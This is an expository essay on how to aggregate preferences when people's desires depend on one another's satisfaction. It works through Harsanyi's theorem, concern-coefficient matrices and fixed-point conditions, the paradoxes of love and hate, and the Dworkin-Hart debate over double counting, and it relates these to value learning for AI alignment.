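# Adding up what people want when people care about each other: altruistic and interdependent desires in preference aggregation

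## What does it mean to want others to get what they want?

Preference aggregation combines what several people want into one ranking of options that a family, a government or a machine can act on. It is simplest when each person wants things only for themselves. But people also want things for each other, which makes aggregation harder because one person's satisfaction can be part of what another person wants.

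Suppose a parent and a grown child each want the other to get what they want. When the child gets a job they had hoped for, the parent gets something they wanted too. The child wanted that for the parent, so the child gains a second time, and the parent gains again from that. If the job itself is worth 10 units of satisfaction to the child, and each counts the other's satisfaction at a fifth of its size, then the job adds 2 for the parent, which adds 0.4 for the child, which adds 0.08 for the parent, and so on. These additions shrink quickly, but they might not if the two cared more about each other. Either way, each person's satisfaction depends on the other's, so neither can be worked out separately.

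This isn't a problem for the two of them, but it is for anyone who has to put a number on each person's satisfaction and add the numbers up. Some proposals for aligning AI with human values would have a machine do this.

### Learning what people want

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from evidence about them, instead of programmers specifying it all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace the main techniques to an assumption borrowed from economics that people act, more or less, to maximise some numerical function, and that an observer can recover this function from their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a function that would explain the behaviour the system has observed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, fits a function to people's judgements of which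 answer is better. Because people make mistakes, the usual model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times the option's expected utility. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and comes closer to always choosing the best option as β grows.

Human errors can also be systematic, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give loss aversion and framing effects as examples. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simple explanations does not rule out the hypothesis that a person is trying to frustrate their own preferences. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), learning from behaviour and learning from feedback both assume that human preferences form a single objective whose authority does not change over time. By contrast, the system in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse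 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns what each value means in a given domain and how each agent ranks the values, which allows for differences between agents.

A system that learned someone's desires perfectly could still serve them badly. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes a man with pneumonia who wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Medicine A is the best, and B would do almost nothing. The man's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi thought that ethics and welfare economics should use informed preferences. He also wanted to set aside spurious preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day.

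Idealised desires extend this idea to what a person would want if better informed and more reflective. *Position* (2026) argues more broadly that AI should follow what people aspire to on reflection, because even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. *Positive Alignment* (2026) traces a similar worry back to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent system should act on what a wiser and better-informed humanity would want.

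### Putting satisfaction on a scale

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research for rarely trying to define values. The theory of aggregation needs only a narrower concept, desires that either come true or don't. A desire is satisfied when it comes true, whatever the person feels, so the parent in the example gains when the child gets the job, even before hearing the news.

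The early utilitarians measured happiness. Harsanyi measured the satisfaction of preferences instead, partly because a pure happiness theory implies that parents who make sacrifices for their children must really be after their own good feelings. He found this absurd. Parents mostly want their children to be happy, and their own pleasure in it is secondary. A measure based on preferences can include such desires, but including them also creates the loop.

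Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to explain how probabilities can turn preferences into numbers. Suppose you like bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least. We give the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut a utility of 0. We then look for a gamble between a banana and a coconut that you would find exactly as good as a strawberry for sure. If that gamble has a 70% chance of a banana, the strawberry has a utility of 0.7. If your choices obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, you prefer one gamble to another exactly when its average utility is higher.

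But the endpoints were arbitrary. If you multiply all your utilities by three, or add five to each, they describe the same preferences just as well. This is harmless when only one person is choosing, but it is a serious problem when we add up different people's utilities. Suppose the parent and child are planning a holiday together. The parent gives the seaside 1 and the mountains 0.4, while the child gives the seaside 0 and the mountains 1. The mountains win by 1.4 to 1. If we triple the parent's numbers, which doesn't change what the parent wants, the seaside wins by 3 to 2.2.

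Adding utilities requires a common unit for people's gains and losses, but not a common zero point. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that people compare utilities all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would get most out of a spare concert ticket. Many economists have doubted that such comparisons mean anything, since nobody has direct access to another mind. Harsanyi answered that they are fallible but meaningful, except perhaps in hard cases such as the enjoyment devotees claim to get from very esoteric art.

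A machine cannot tell which friend loves Mozart unless someone gives it a way to make the comparison. A normalisation is a rule for putting different people's utilities on a common scale, and no such rule follows from the preferences alone. One much-studied rule sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, then adds the utilities. It is usually called relative utilitarianism, as in Mori (2026), *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*. Removing a losing option can change the result, which is odd for a rule that sounds fair. Suppose the holiday includes a third option, staying at home, which the parent puts at 0 and the child at 0.3. The numbers above are then already normalised, and the mountains win. If staying at home is removed, the mountains become the parent's worst option and drop from 0.4 to 0, and the vote is a tie. Other rules equalise how widely each person's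 utilities vary, but they need an assumption about how likely the various outcomes are.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities, rather than multiplying them or looking only at the worst-off person, is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its conditions for a fixed population. Each person's ranking of gambles and the collective ranking must all obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The collective ranking must also respect the Pareto condition: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must prefer it too. Greaves's version of this condition is slightly stronger, and also covers cases where some people gain and the rest are indifferent. If these conditions hold, the collective utility is a weighted sum of the individual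 utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the adding comes from. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, and the question is how good it would be to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Count two bananas as 1 on the collective scale and two coconuts as 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry; tails gives both of them coconuts.
- Heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut; tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry.

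Ann has the same chances in both tosses, and so does Bob. Neither has any reason to prefer one toss, so the tosses are equally good by the Pareto condition. The value of a toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, so the value of apple-and-strawberry must equal the value of Ann's apple alone plus the value of Bob's strawberry alone. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the collective ranking must match Ann's, so her apple is worth her utility for it, *a*, times some weight *w*. Bob's strawberry is likewise worth his utility *s* times a weight *v*, and the total is *aw* + *sv*.

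Someone who thinks equality matters in itself can object at the coin-toss step, because only the second toss is certain to leave one person with a coconut. Greaves mentions this objection as a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles. However, Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that a collective utility that nearly satisfies the condition stays correspondingly close to a weighted sum.

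The fruit example also assumes that Ann does not care what Bob eats. If she does, her utilities have to cover whole outcomes, including Bob's fruit. The theorem still holds, because it does not restrict what people's preferences can be about. A parent's desires for a child enter the sum in the same way as the parent's taste in holidays.

The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the result to an AI that has to combine everyone's preferences, and concludes that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. That is a strong reason to take weighted sums seriously, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. All its conditions would hold whether *w* was 0.5 or 0.99. Using an unweighted sum doesn't avoid the problem because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe, one can always build the weights into the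 scales. In the holiday example, tripling the parent's numbers was the same as giving the parent triple weight.

### Two kinds of concern

A personal desire is about one's own life, leaving aside what happens to others. Personal utility, written *p*, measures how well a person's personal desires are satisfied. An other-regarding desire is about how things go for someone else, and it can be kind or hostile. Total utility, written *U*, is a person's personal utility plus the utility they get from their concern for others.

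Other-regarding desires come in two kinds. A parent may have satisfaction-directed concern, which economists call non-paternalistic altruism, and want their child to have whatever career the child wants. Or the parent may have outcome-directed concern, which economists call paternalistic, and want the child to become a doctor whether or not the child wants to. Hostile desires divide in the same way. One rival wants you to fail at whatever you attempt, while another only wants you out of the neighbourhood.

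Economic models more often assume the first kind, according to Mori, but there is experimental evidence for the second. Mori cites a study by Jacobsson and colleagues in which people preferred giving others a health treatment to giving them cash. Donors who cared only that the recipients got what they wanted would have had good reason to give cash, since the recipients could then choose how to spend it.

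Only satisfaction-directed concern creates a loop. The parent's total utility is then

*U*(parent) = *p*(parent) + *c* × *U*(child),

where *c* is the concern coefficient, the number by which one person's utility is multiplied when it enters another's. It was 0.2 in the opening example, and for spite it is negative. The child's equation has *U*(parent) on its right-hand side, so neither equation can be worked out before the other. An assignment of utilities that fits everyone's equations at once is a fixed point. With outcome-directed concern, the last term would instead be the value that the parent puts on the child's being a doctor. One can check whether the child is a doctor without asking how satisfied anybody is, and the circle never starts. Satisfaction-directed concern does not always start it either. It has to come back round, directly or through other people, so a parent who cares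 about an indifferent child is in no loop at all.

### Will and interests

An AI that adds up people's utilities could be adding up what they want overall (their will) or what is good for them (their interests). Mori gives the example of a wealthy person who cares about fairness and supports a more progressive tax, even though it will leave them with less to spend. The tax counts as a gain for this person in a sum of wills, but as a loss in a sum of interests, at least if interests are measured by consumption.

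Harsanyi's theorem applies whether the rankings are people's preferences, as Greaves notes Harsanyi himself took them to be, or rankings of what is better for each person. The two coincide if getting what you want is what is good for you, but the example of the wealthy voter makes that hard to accept without some restriction. Adding interests also raises an older dispute. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi on the ground that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning that such utilities could fail to capture.

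A person's interests probably aren't just their personal desires. Harsanyi discusses a proposal to define a person's utility by only those desires that concern conditions significantly affecting their own life. This would count desires about the well-being of family and close friends but exclude those about events in remote parts of the universe, so a child's flourishing would be part of the parent's own good. Harsanyi thought the restriction sensible though perhaps unnecessary. But he also held that the social sum should exclude all "external preferences", roughly those about other people's lives, so even for him, the number that describes how a person's life is going need not be the one added to the sum.

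Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that adding up people's expressed preferences may not track their welfare. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue more generally that a designer who aggregates people's views still has to make moral commitments, and that aggregation tends to make those commitments harder to see. Choosing between people's will and their interests is one such commitment, and a designer who simply adds up whatever the system has learned has already made that choice.

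Adding up the parent's and child's utilities therefore raises problems of consistency, counting and weighting. First, their concerns for each other may not allow definite utilities for the two of them. Second, the child's job appears in both the child's utility and the parent's, and one has to decide whether this counts the child twice or correctly records that two people wanted the same thing. Third, once every concern has been worked through, a person's social weight, meaning how much their personal utility counts in the final sum, may depend on how many people care about them and on how much they care about others. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine what that weight should be.

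## When do desires about each other's satisfaction have one consistent solution?

The circle between the parent and the child is less of a problem than it looks. Write *U*₁ for the child's total utility and *U*₂ for the parent's. If the child's concern coefficient for the parent is *a*, and the parent's for the child is *b*, then

*U*₁ = *p*₁ + *aU*₂

*U*₂ = *p*₂ + *bU*₁

These are two equations with two unknowns, and school algebra solves them. Putting the second into the first gives *U*₁ = *p*₁ + *ap*₂ + *abU*₁. Collecting the *U*₁ terms then gives

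*U*₁ = (*p*₁ + *ap*₂) / (1 − *ab*),

and likewise *U*₂ = (*p*₂ + *bp*₁) / (1 − *ab*). In the opening example the job was worth 10 to the child, nothing directly to the parent, and both coefficients were 0.2. The child's total utility is therefore 10/0.96, or about 10.42, and the parent's is 2/0.96, or about 2.08.

Adding up the echoes in that example gives the same numbers. The child gets 10, then 0.4, then 0.016, and so on, because each trip to the parent and back multiplies the gain by *ab* = 0.04. These gains add up to 10/(1 − *ab*). With two people, almost everything that can go wrong depends on the product *ab*.

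### More than two people

For a larger group, we can put the concern coefficients in a table *A*, with one row for each person. Row 3 holds person 3's coefficients for everyone else, and the diagonal is zero because *p* already covers what people want for themselves. The whole system is then *U* = *p* + *AU*, and its solution is

*U* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*p*,

where *I* is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 stands for the matrix version of division. The echoes are the terms of the series *p* + *Ap* + *A*²*p* + *A*³*p* and so on. Suppose a grandmother has a coefficient of 0.5 for the parent and none for the child, and the parent has 0.4 for the child. The child's job still adds 2 to the grandmother's utility, since *A*² contains the product 0.5 × 0.4. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, call it a provocative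 trait of such models that one person's satisfaction can depend on that of someone they never deal with.

Whether the echoes die out depends on the largest eigenvalue of *A*. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the table multiplies some pattern of utilities without changing its proportions. If nobody's concern is hostile, the largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the echoes grow or shrink per round in the long run. If it is below 1, the echoes always die out and their sum is the only solution. If it is 1 or more, at least some gains echo for ever. For two people the largest eigenvalue is √(*ab*), because an echo takes two rounds to come back and is multiplied by *ab* over those two rounds.

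An easier test is whether each person's coefficients sum to less than 1, which is enough to guarantee one consistent solution. If no sum exceeds 0.8, the largest gain in each round is at most 0.8 times the largest in the round before, so after ten rounds it is at most 11% of its original size. The test also works with hostile desires if we ignore the minus signs when adding up the coefficients. But desires that fail the test can still have one consistent solution. For example, a parent who counts the child's utility double fails it, but if the child counts the parent's at a tenth, *ab* is only 0.2 and there is still one solution.

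If *n* people all have the same coefficient *c* for one another, the largest eigenvalue is (*n* − 1)*c*, so larger groups need smaller coefficients to keep it below 1. The coefficient must be below a quarter in a family of five, and below about one in eight billion in a population of eight billion. If everyone in that population counted every stranger's satisfaction at a thousandth, the largest eigenvalue would be about eight million.

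Concern for a group can have the same effect. Simon and colleagues describe a volunteer organisation whose members care about its success, which depends partly on how satisfied the members are, and treat the organisation as one more person. Consistency then depends on the sum, over all members, of each member's coefficient for the group times the group's coefficient for that member. With coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1, this sum is 0.6 for twenty members and 1.2 for forty, so adding members could remove the consistent solution even if no one cares more than before.

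### Units and infinite families

Comparing two policies requires utilities that follow from people's circumstances. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asked when a system of interdependent utilities gives each person a unique utility function over allocations (who consumes what). Bergstrom showed that dominant-diagonal matrices are useful for studying the well-behaved systems. In the simplest form of diagonal dominance, the diagonal entry in each row is larger than the sum of the other entries, ignoring signs. The diagonal entries of *I* − *A* are all 1, so this condition is the same as the test above.

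Economists also use a more general version of the test, in which they may first change the units of people's utilities. For the parent with a coefficient of 2 and the child with 0.1, measuring the parent's utility in units three times as large lowers the parent's coefficient to 2/3 and raises the child's to 0.3, so both pass. For kind desires, some choice of units lets everyone pass exactly when the largest eigenvalue is below 1.

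The size of a single concern coefficient therefore depends on the units and means little on its own. The product *ab* is the same in any units, so the normalisation one later chooses doesn't affect whether two people's desires are consistent.

Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, object to this way of modelling altruism. Putting the child's utility inside the parent's makes the parent's preferences depend on the numerical scale of the child's utility, which nobody can observe. Two utility functions can rank the child's options in the same order and still give the parent different preferences under the same formula. Multiplying the child's utility by a positive constant is harmless if the coefficient is adjusted to match, but no coefficient can make up for a nonlinear change of scale. Utilities derived from preferences over gambles avoid the worst of this problem, because only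 their unit and zero point are arbitrary.

Simon and colleagues do not use gambles, so they need a substitute, which they call midvalue consistency. If the child regards two steps up a career ladder as equal improvements, the parent must also regard them as equal improvements for the child. This is demanding because it is easy to want someone to be satisfied while misjudging how much each thing would satisfy them.

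Bergstrom also extended the theory to infinitely many people, which we need to model concern between generations. Suppose each generation cares only about the next, with a coefficient *c* below 1. The first generation's utility is then *p*₁ + *cp*₂ + *c*²*p*₃ and so on, which is finite if the personal utilities stay within bounds. But this is no longer the only solution, because we could add 1 to the first generation's utility, 1/*c* to the second's, 1/*c*² to the third's and so on, and every equation would still hold. Each generation would be better off only because the next one was, even though no one's personal utility had changed. These extra solutions grow without limit, so we can exclude them by requiring that utilities stay within bounds.

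### Treating concern as a share

Another way to keep the echoes under control is to give each person a fixed amount of weight to divide between themselves and others. Simon and colleagues do this for a couple:

*U*₁ = *αp*₁ + (1 − *α*)*U*₂

*U*₂ = *βp*₂ + (1 − *β*)*U*₁

They distinguish this "general altruism" from "specific altruism", in which each person cares only about the other's personal utility. Specific altruism has no loop, but they think general altruism better captures wanting someone to get what they want, since what your partner wants includes things for you and for others.

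Their equations have a unique solution unless *α* and *β* are both zero:

*U*₁ = [*αp*₁ + (1 − *α*)*βp*₂] / [1 − (1 − *α*)(1 − *β*)].

If each partner gives equal weight to their own personal utility and the other's total utility, each one's total utility is two thirds of their own personal utility plus one third of the other's. Partners who care about each other's total satisfaction in this way can still want different things. Suppose restaurant A is worth 10 to one partner and 2 to the other, while restaurant B is worth 4 and 7. In total utility, the first partner still prefers A by 7.3 to 5, and the second still prefers B by 6 to 4.7. Simon and colleagues prove that the partners' total utilities coincide only where their personal utilities do.

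The same paper covers concern that isn't simply proportional. Let *f*₁ be the rule that gives person 1's utility from *p*₁ and *U*₂, and *f*₂ the corresponding rule for person 2. If a solution exists at some outcome, one can work out both utilities from the personal ones in the neighbourhood of that outcome, provided that

(∂*f*₁/∂*U*₂) × (∂*f*₂/∂*U*₁) ≠ 1.

Each factor is the rate at which one person's utility responds to the other's, so in the linear model the condition is *ab* ≠ 1. With more people, the determinant of the corresponding version of *I* − *A* must not be zero. Simon and colleagues point out that this is hardly restrictive, because the slightest change in anyone's concern would fix a violation. But the condition also allows *a* = *b* = 2, whose solution makes no sense. They would exclude such pairs by requiring that the product not exceed 1, and they expect the usual interview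 methods of decision analysis to ensure this, since those methods make each person's weights sum to 1. Someone who estimates concern from behaviour has no such guarantee and would have to check the product.

*Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson, 2019) applies the idea of shares to networks of any size. In its local model, a person's utility is a weighted sum of their own personal utility and their neighbours' personal utilities. For example, a parent choosing a film for family night may care only about how entertaining the children will find it. In its global model, the sum uses the neighbours' total utilities instead. For example, a company in a supply chain depends on how well its suppliers and customers are doing overall. The choice of model can change which option is best for the group.

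The local model needs no solving. For the global model, Salehi-Abari and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution if three conditions hold:

- no weight is negative;
- each person's weights, including the weight on their own personal utility, sum to 1;
- everyone puts at least some weight on their own personal utility.

Under these conditions, each person's weights on others must sum to less than 1, so any case that meets them also passes the easy test. But the conditions also mean that the theorem doesn't cover envy or spite.

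They also prove that one can reach the solution step by step. Everyone starts with a guess at their own utility, then repeatedly updates it using their friends' current utilities. After *t* rounds, the largest error is at most (1 − *w*)*ᵗ* times the largest error at the start, where *w* is the smallest weight that anyone puts on their own personal utility. If *w* is 0.3, thirteen rounds are enough to cut the largest error to 1% of its starting size. If *w* is 0.05, the bound guarantees this only after ninety. If everyone starts from their personal utility, one round gives the local model's answer, so the local model is a first approximation to the global one.

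The algorithm can often rule out an option before the utilities settle. In a three-person example with two options, one option trails by 1.12 after five rounds, and later rounds can change the gap by at most 1.01, so the algorithm can drop the trailing option at that point.

Salehi-Abari and colleagues remark that one can always rescale each person's weights to sum to 1. In the local model this only changes the units of each person's utility, but in the global model it can change what people want. Suppose two people each give weight 1 to their own personal utility and weight 2 to the other's utility. Dividing the weights by 3 gives 1/3 and 2/3, and a well-behaved solution in which *U*₁ = (3*p*₁ + 2*p*₂)/5. But it also reduces the product of their concern coefficients from 4 to 4/9. A change of units cannot alter that product, so the rescaled pair care less about each other than the original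 pair did.

### Too much love

Suppose two lovers care only for each other and have no personal desires. Their equations are *U*₁ = *U*₂ and *U*₂ = *U*₁, which hold whenever the two utilities are equal, whether both are 5 or both are −300. If you ask them where they want to have dinner, each will say "wherever you like". If one of them had a preference, that would settle it. In the model of Simon and colleagues, if only one partner is completely selfless, both utilities equal the other partner's personal utility.

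Adding personal desires without reducing people's concern for each other can leave no solution at all. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, use an example from the economist David Pearce in which *U*₁ = 1 + *U*₂ and *U*₂ = 1 + *U*₁. Each person would have to be better off than the other by 1, which is impossible. As in the previous case, *ab* = 1, so the formula divides by zero.

An exact 1 is unlikely in practice, but a value close to 1 also causes problems. The formula multiplies everything by about 50 if both coefficients are 0.99, and by about 100 if both are 0.995. So an error of half a percent in estimating how much two devoted people care about each other would roughly double both their utilities and the couple's influence on any sum.

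When *ab* is greater than 1, the formula works again, but its answers are strange. With *a* = *b* = 2,

*U*₁ = −(*p*₁ + 2*p*₂)/3.

If both personal utilities are 3, both total utilities are −3. If person 1's life improves, so that *p*₁ rises to 6, the total utilities fall to −4 and −5, so an improvement in one person's life leaves two people who adore each other worse off. Ray and Vohra draw this case from Pearce and from *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, a pair of puzzles by Bergstrom. In one puzzle, Romeo and Juliet are as fond of spaghetti as they are of each other. They wear thin clothes and have "abdominal hedonimeters", presumably so that each can see how happy the other is.

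Pearce argued that no sensible process leads to this solution. If *p*₁ falls by 1, person 1 first loses 1, so person 2 loses 2, so person 1 loses another 4, and the losses keep growing. The two people never reach the slightly higher utilities that the formula gives.

Hatred can do the same. In an example that Bergstrom constructed for Ray and Vohra, Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy whiskey and can drink at most 1 unit, and each has a coefficient of −2 on the other's utility. The product of the coefficients is again 4, and the solution is *U*₁ = (−*p*₁ + 2*p*₂)/3. According to this solution, each man's own whiskey makes him worse off, so neither drinks, and both have a utility of 0. If each drank 1 unit, both would have a utility of 1/3.

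Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if it has exactly one solution and if the equations always turn utilities beyond some size into smaller ones. They also assume that this holds for every subgroup when the others' utilities are held fixed, and that people's utilities respond continuously to each other's. They then prove that an action benefits a person once everyone's utilities have adjusted to each other exactly when it would benefit them if everyone else's utility stayed fixed. This equivalence fails for Hatfield and McCoy. Their main theorem covers any mixture of love and hate. If people in a coherent system affect each other only through their utilities, and each does what is best for themselves given what the others do, then no alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

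### Love on one side and hate on the other

Suppose person 1 loves person 2, but person 2 hates person 1, so *U*₁ = *p*₁ + *U*₂ and *U*₂ = *p*₂ − *U*₁. Then *ab* = −1, and the formula divides by 2. With *p*₁ = 4 and *p*₂ = 2, the only solution is *U*₁ = 3 and *U*₂ = −1.

But updating step by step never reaches the solution. If both start at 0 and update at the same time, they go to 4 and 2, then 6 and −2, then 2 and −4, and then back to 0 and 0. Person 1's good fortune upsets person 2, which upsets person 1, which pleases person 2, and so on.

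I don't think this counts against the solution.

The values average exactly 3 and −1 over the cycle, and if each person moves only halfway at each step, the two of them spiral in to those values. The pair with *a* = *b* = 2 move away from their solution however small the steps are. For two people, small enough steps lead to the solution exactly when *ab* is below 1, which is also exactly when an improvement in someone's own life raises their own total utility. Satisfaction in the sense used here isn't a feeling, so a desire can come true without anyone updating anything. Updating is a way to test a solution, and the lover and the hater's solution passes a fair version of the test, with smaller steps.

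### Desires that are either satisfied or not

The desires of the lover and the hater have no consistent solution if satisfaction is all or nothing. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, considers two people whose only desires are about each other: A wants B to be well off, and B wants A to be badly off. Suppose that being well off just means having one's desires satisfied. If A is well off, then A's desire has come true, so B is well off. But then B's desire has come true, so A is badly off. If A is badly off, the same reasoning shows that A is well off. This works like the liar paradox, in which the sentence "this sentence is false" is true if it is false and false if it is true.

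Philosophers usually discuss the version with one person. Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, imagines Epimenides, who has a desire of intensity 5 for an apple, which he doesn't get, and a desire of intensity 10 for his life to go badly. If the second desire is satisfied, his life scores 10 − 5 = 5, so it is going well and the desire isn't satisfied. If the desire isn't satisfied, his life scores −10 − 5 = −15, so it is going badly and the desire is satisfied.

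Bradley also gives a version in which the loop spans two days. On Tuesday my only desire is that my life not go well on Wednesday, and on Wednesday my only desire is that it go well on Tuesday. Neither desire refers to itself or to my life as a whole, so banning desires that do wouldn't rule out this case.

In a simple loop like this, where each person's only desire concerns the next person, an odd number of hostile desires produces a contradiction, while an even number allows two consistent answers. For example, two lovers can both be well off or both badly off. With two enemies, one must be well off and the other badly off, but it could be either of them.

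One response is to deny that anyone can have the paradoxical desires. Skow finds this hard to accept, especially with two people, because whether A can want something for B would then depend on what B wants. The response is odd even for one person. Suppose someone wants to be badly off, with intensity 10, and is eating peanuts, which they want with intensity 20. Their life is going well, so their desire to be badly off is frustrated and there is no contradiction. But once their desire for peanuts fell below 10, they would suddenly have to stop wanting to be badly off, though nothing else had changed.

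The philosopher Chris Heathwood replied that the paradox isn't specific to theories of welfare. Someone could want most of their desires to be frustrated, which leads to the same contradiction whatever one thinks makes a life go well. Bradley answers that wanting one's life to go badly seems coherent, and becomes paradoxical only if one equates a good life with satisfied desires. That is a fair reply about welfare, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction in aggregating desires. Satisfaction-directed concern is about whether other people's desires are satisfied, so the contradiction can arise without a theory of the good life.

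### Satisfaction by degrees

Skow's own solution is to let satisfaction come in degrees. Someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01 has, plausibly, got some of what they wanted. Suppose a person's ordinary desires leave them at −6, and they also want to be badly off, with intensity 10. Let welfare run from −20 to 20, and let the desire to be badly off be fully satisfied at −20, fully frustrated at 20, and in proportion between. A welfare level *W* then has to satisfy

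*W* = −6 − 10 × *W*/20,

which gives *W* = −4. The desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 0.2 and adds 2 points, which is not enough to make the person well off, and the contradiction is gone.

A solution can exist even if the relationship isn't a straight line. As welfare rises, the satisfaction it implies falls from 4 to −16, and if it falls without jumping, it must equal the welfare level at some point. With several people, the argument needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose everyone's utility must lie between a floor and a ceiling, and the rule for computing each person's utility from the others' is continuous and never gives a value outside those bounds. Then at least one assignment of utilities is consistent with all their concerns at once, however they love and hate each other. Ray and Vohra use the same theorem to show that their games have equilibria.

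A sharp cut-off remains impossible, so no one in the paradoxical situation can have a desire to be badly off that is completely satisfied just below zero and not at all at zero or above. Skow doubts that people have such desires, or that they could tell by introspection if they did. Feeling completely satisfied on learning that one's life is going badly shows only how strong the feeling is, not how fully the desire is satisfied. Many ordinary desires, such as the desire that the child get the job, do seem to be all or nothing, but only the desires that close a loop need to be satisfiable by degrees.

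If satisfaction comes in degrees, Skow's A and B, who want nothing else, can consistently both be at zero. A similar result holds without numbers. Dziewulski and Woźny describe a "conformist", whose preferences always copy the other person's, and a "contrarian", whose preferences are always the reverse. They study only cases where one person's preferences depend on the other's but not vice versa. If we pair a conformist with a contrarian, though, their preferences are consistent only if both are indifferent between everything. Two conformists could have any preferences, as long as they shared them.

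Allowing degrees of satisfaction guarantees a solution, but not a unique one. Ray and Vohra give an example from Vásquez and Weretka in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's, so both can be at 0 or both at 1. Skow suggests that there may be no fact about how well off a person is if their only desire is to be well off. He adds that combining the desire theory with standard consequentialism, which ranks outcomes by how good they are, would require a definite number. Adding up utilities would require one too.

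### What a solution on paper can mean

A floor and a ceiling also help to explain the pair with *a* = *b* = 2. Suppose each has a personal utility of 1, and neither's total utility can go above 10 or below −10. Without these limits, the only solution is −1 for both. With them, there are three solutions, with both at 10, both at −10, or both at −1. If the two start above −1 and update at the same time, they raise each other's utility until both reach 10, and if they start below −1, they lower it until both reach −10.

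The −1 is therefore a poor measure of how well off these two people are. It is the tipping point between a good state and a bad one, which is also why it falls when their lives improve. If both personal utilities rise to 2, the tipping point falls to −2, so the couple can recover from a worse start. Reading the −2 as their welfare would make this improvement look like a loss.

Anyone adding up the two people's utilities must still choose between totals of 20 and −20. A natural rule would be to start from their personal utilities and repeatedly update each person's utility in response to the other's, which here leads to 20. But this rule is an extra assumption, and a tiny change in personal utilities can reverse its result. It would still give 20 if both personal utilities were 0.01, but −20 if both were −0.01.

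## Does adding up altruistic desires count some people twice?

Suppose a swimmer wants the town to build a pool, and a neighbour who never swims wants it built for the swimmer's sake. If the swimmer's desire has a strength of 10 and the neighbour's has a strength of 3, they add up to 13, although only the swimmer will use the pool. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used a swimming pool as an example in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He thought that including external preferences such as the neighbour's in a utilitarian sum was a "form of double counting".

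The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed in "Between Utility and Rights", a 1979 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*. Giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one would be double counting. But with the pool, the sum includes the swimmer's desire once and the neighbour's once. Leaving out the neighbour's desire would be "undercounting", which Hart thought was presumably just as bad. He also argued that when England reformed its law on homosexuality in 1967, support from heterosexuals who had nothing to gain may well have decided the matter against other heterosexuals who opposed the reform. Hart could not see how the losing side, or anyone else, could complain that counting these supporters' wishes had failed to treat people as equals. He added that the charge of double counting fits hostile desires even less well, because then no one's desire gets any support from anyone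 else's.

Hart was counting desires, while Dworkin was counting the people whom the desires are about. In the sum 10 + 3, each of the two desires counts once, but one person's swimming counts for 1.3 times what it is worth to the swimmer. This is because the neighbour's concern coefficient of 0.3 raises the swimmer's social weight from 1 to 1.3. A spiteful neighbour with a coefficient of −0.3 would lower it from 1 to 0.7. Nobody would call that double counting, although it changes the weight by the same amount.

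### Are preferences like votes?

Dworkin later said that he had meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument, and he didn't insist on the phrase. But he rejected the charge of undercounting. He imagined a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If their wish is counted, Sarah's preferences count once on her own account and again through the people who love her. According to Dworkin, leaving out their wish would not cheat them, because someone who reports a preference for Sarah's success still has all their other preferences, at full strength, whereas someone who votes for her success has used up their vote and could complain if officials threw it away.

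Whether this is right depends on the normalisation. Relative utilitarianism puts each person's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, which limits how much anyone can add to the sum. Suppose one of Sarah's admirers has two equally strong wishes, one for their own life and one for hers, and any combination of the two can come true. Each wish is then worth half a point, whereas someone who doesn't care about Sarah has a whole point for their own life. Under this rule, caring about Sarah does use up influence, as casting a vote would. If we remove the wish about Sarah and don't rescale the other, the admirer has only half a point, and Hart's complaint is fair.

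Dworkin's main argument was that counting people's preferences about what others get is inconsistent with the appeal of utilitarianism. He thought utilitarianism is attractive because it treats people as equals, with nobody more entitled than anyone else to have their preferences satisfied. A constitution that gave Sarah's preferences double weight would be unacceptable. But a neutral constitution can give her much the same advantage if enough people want her to have it and their wish is counted. Dworkin's starker example is a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews.

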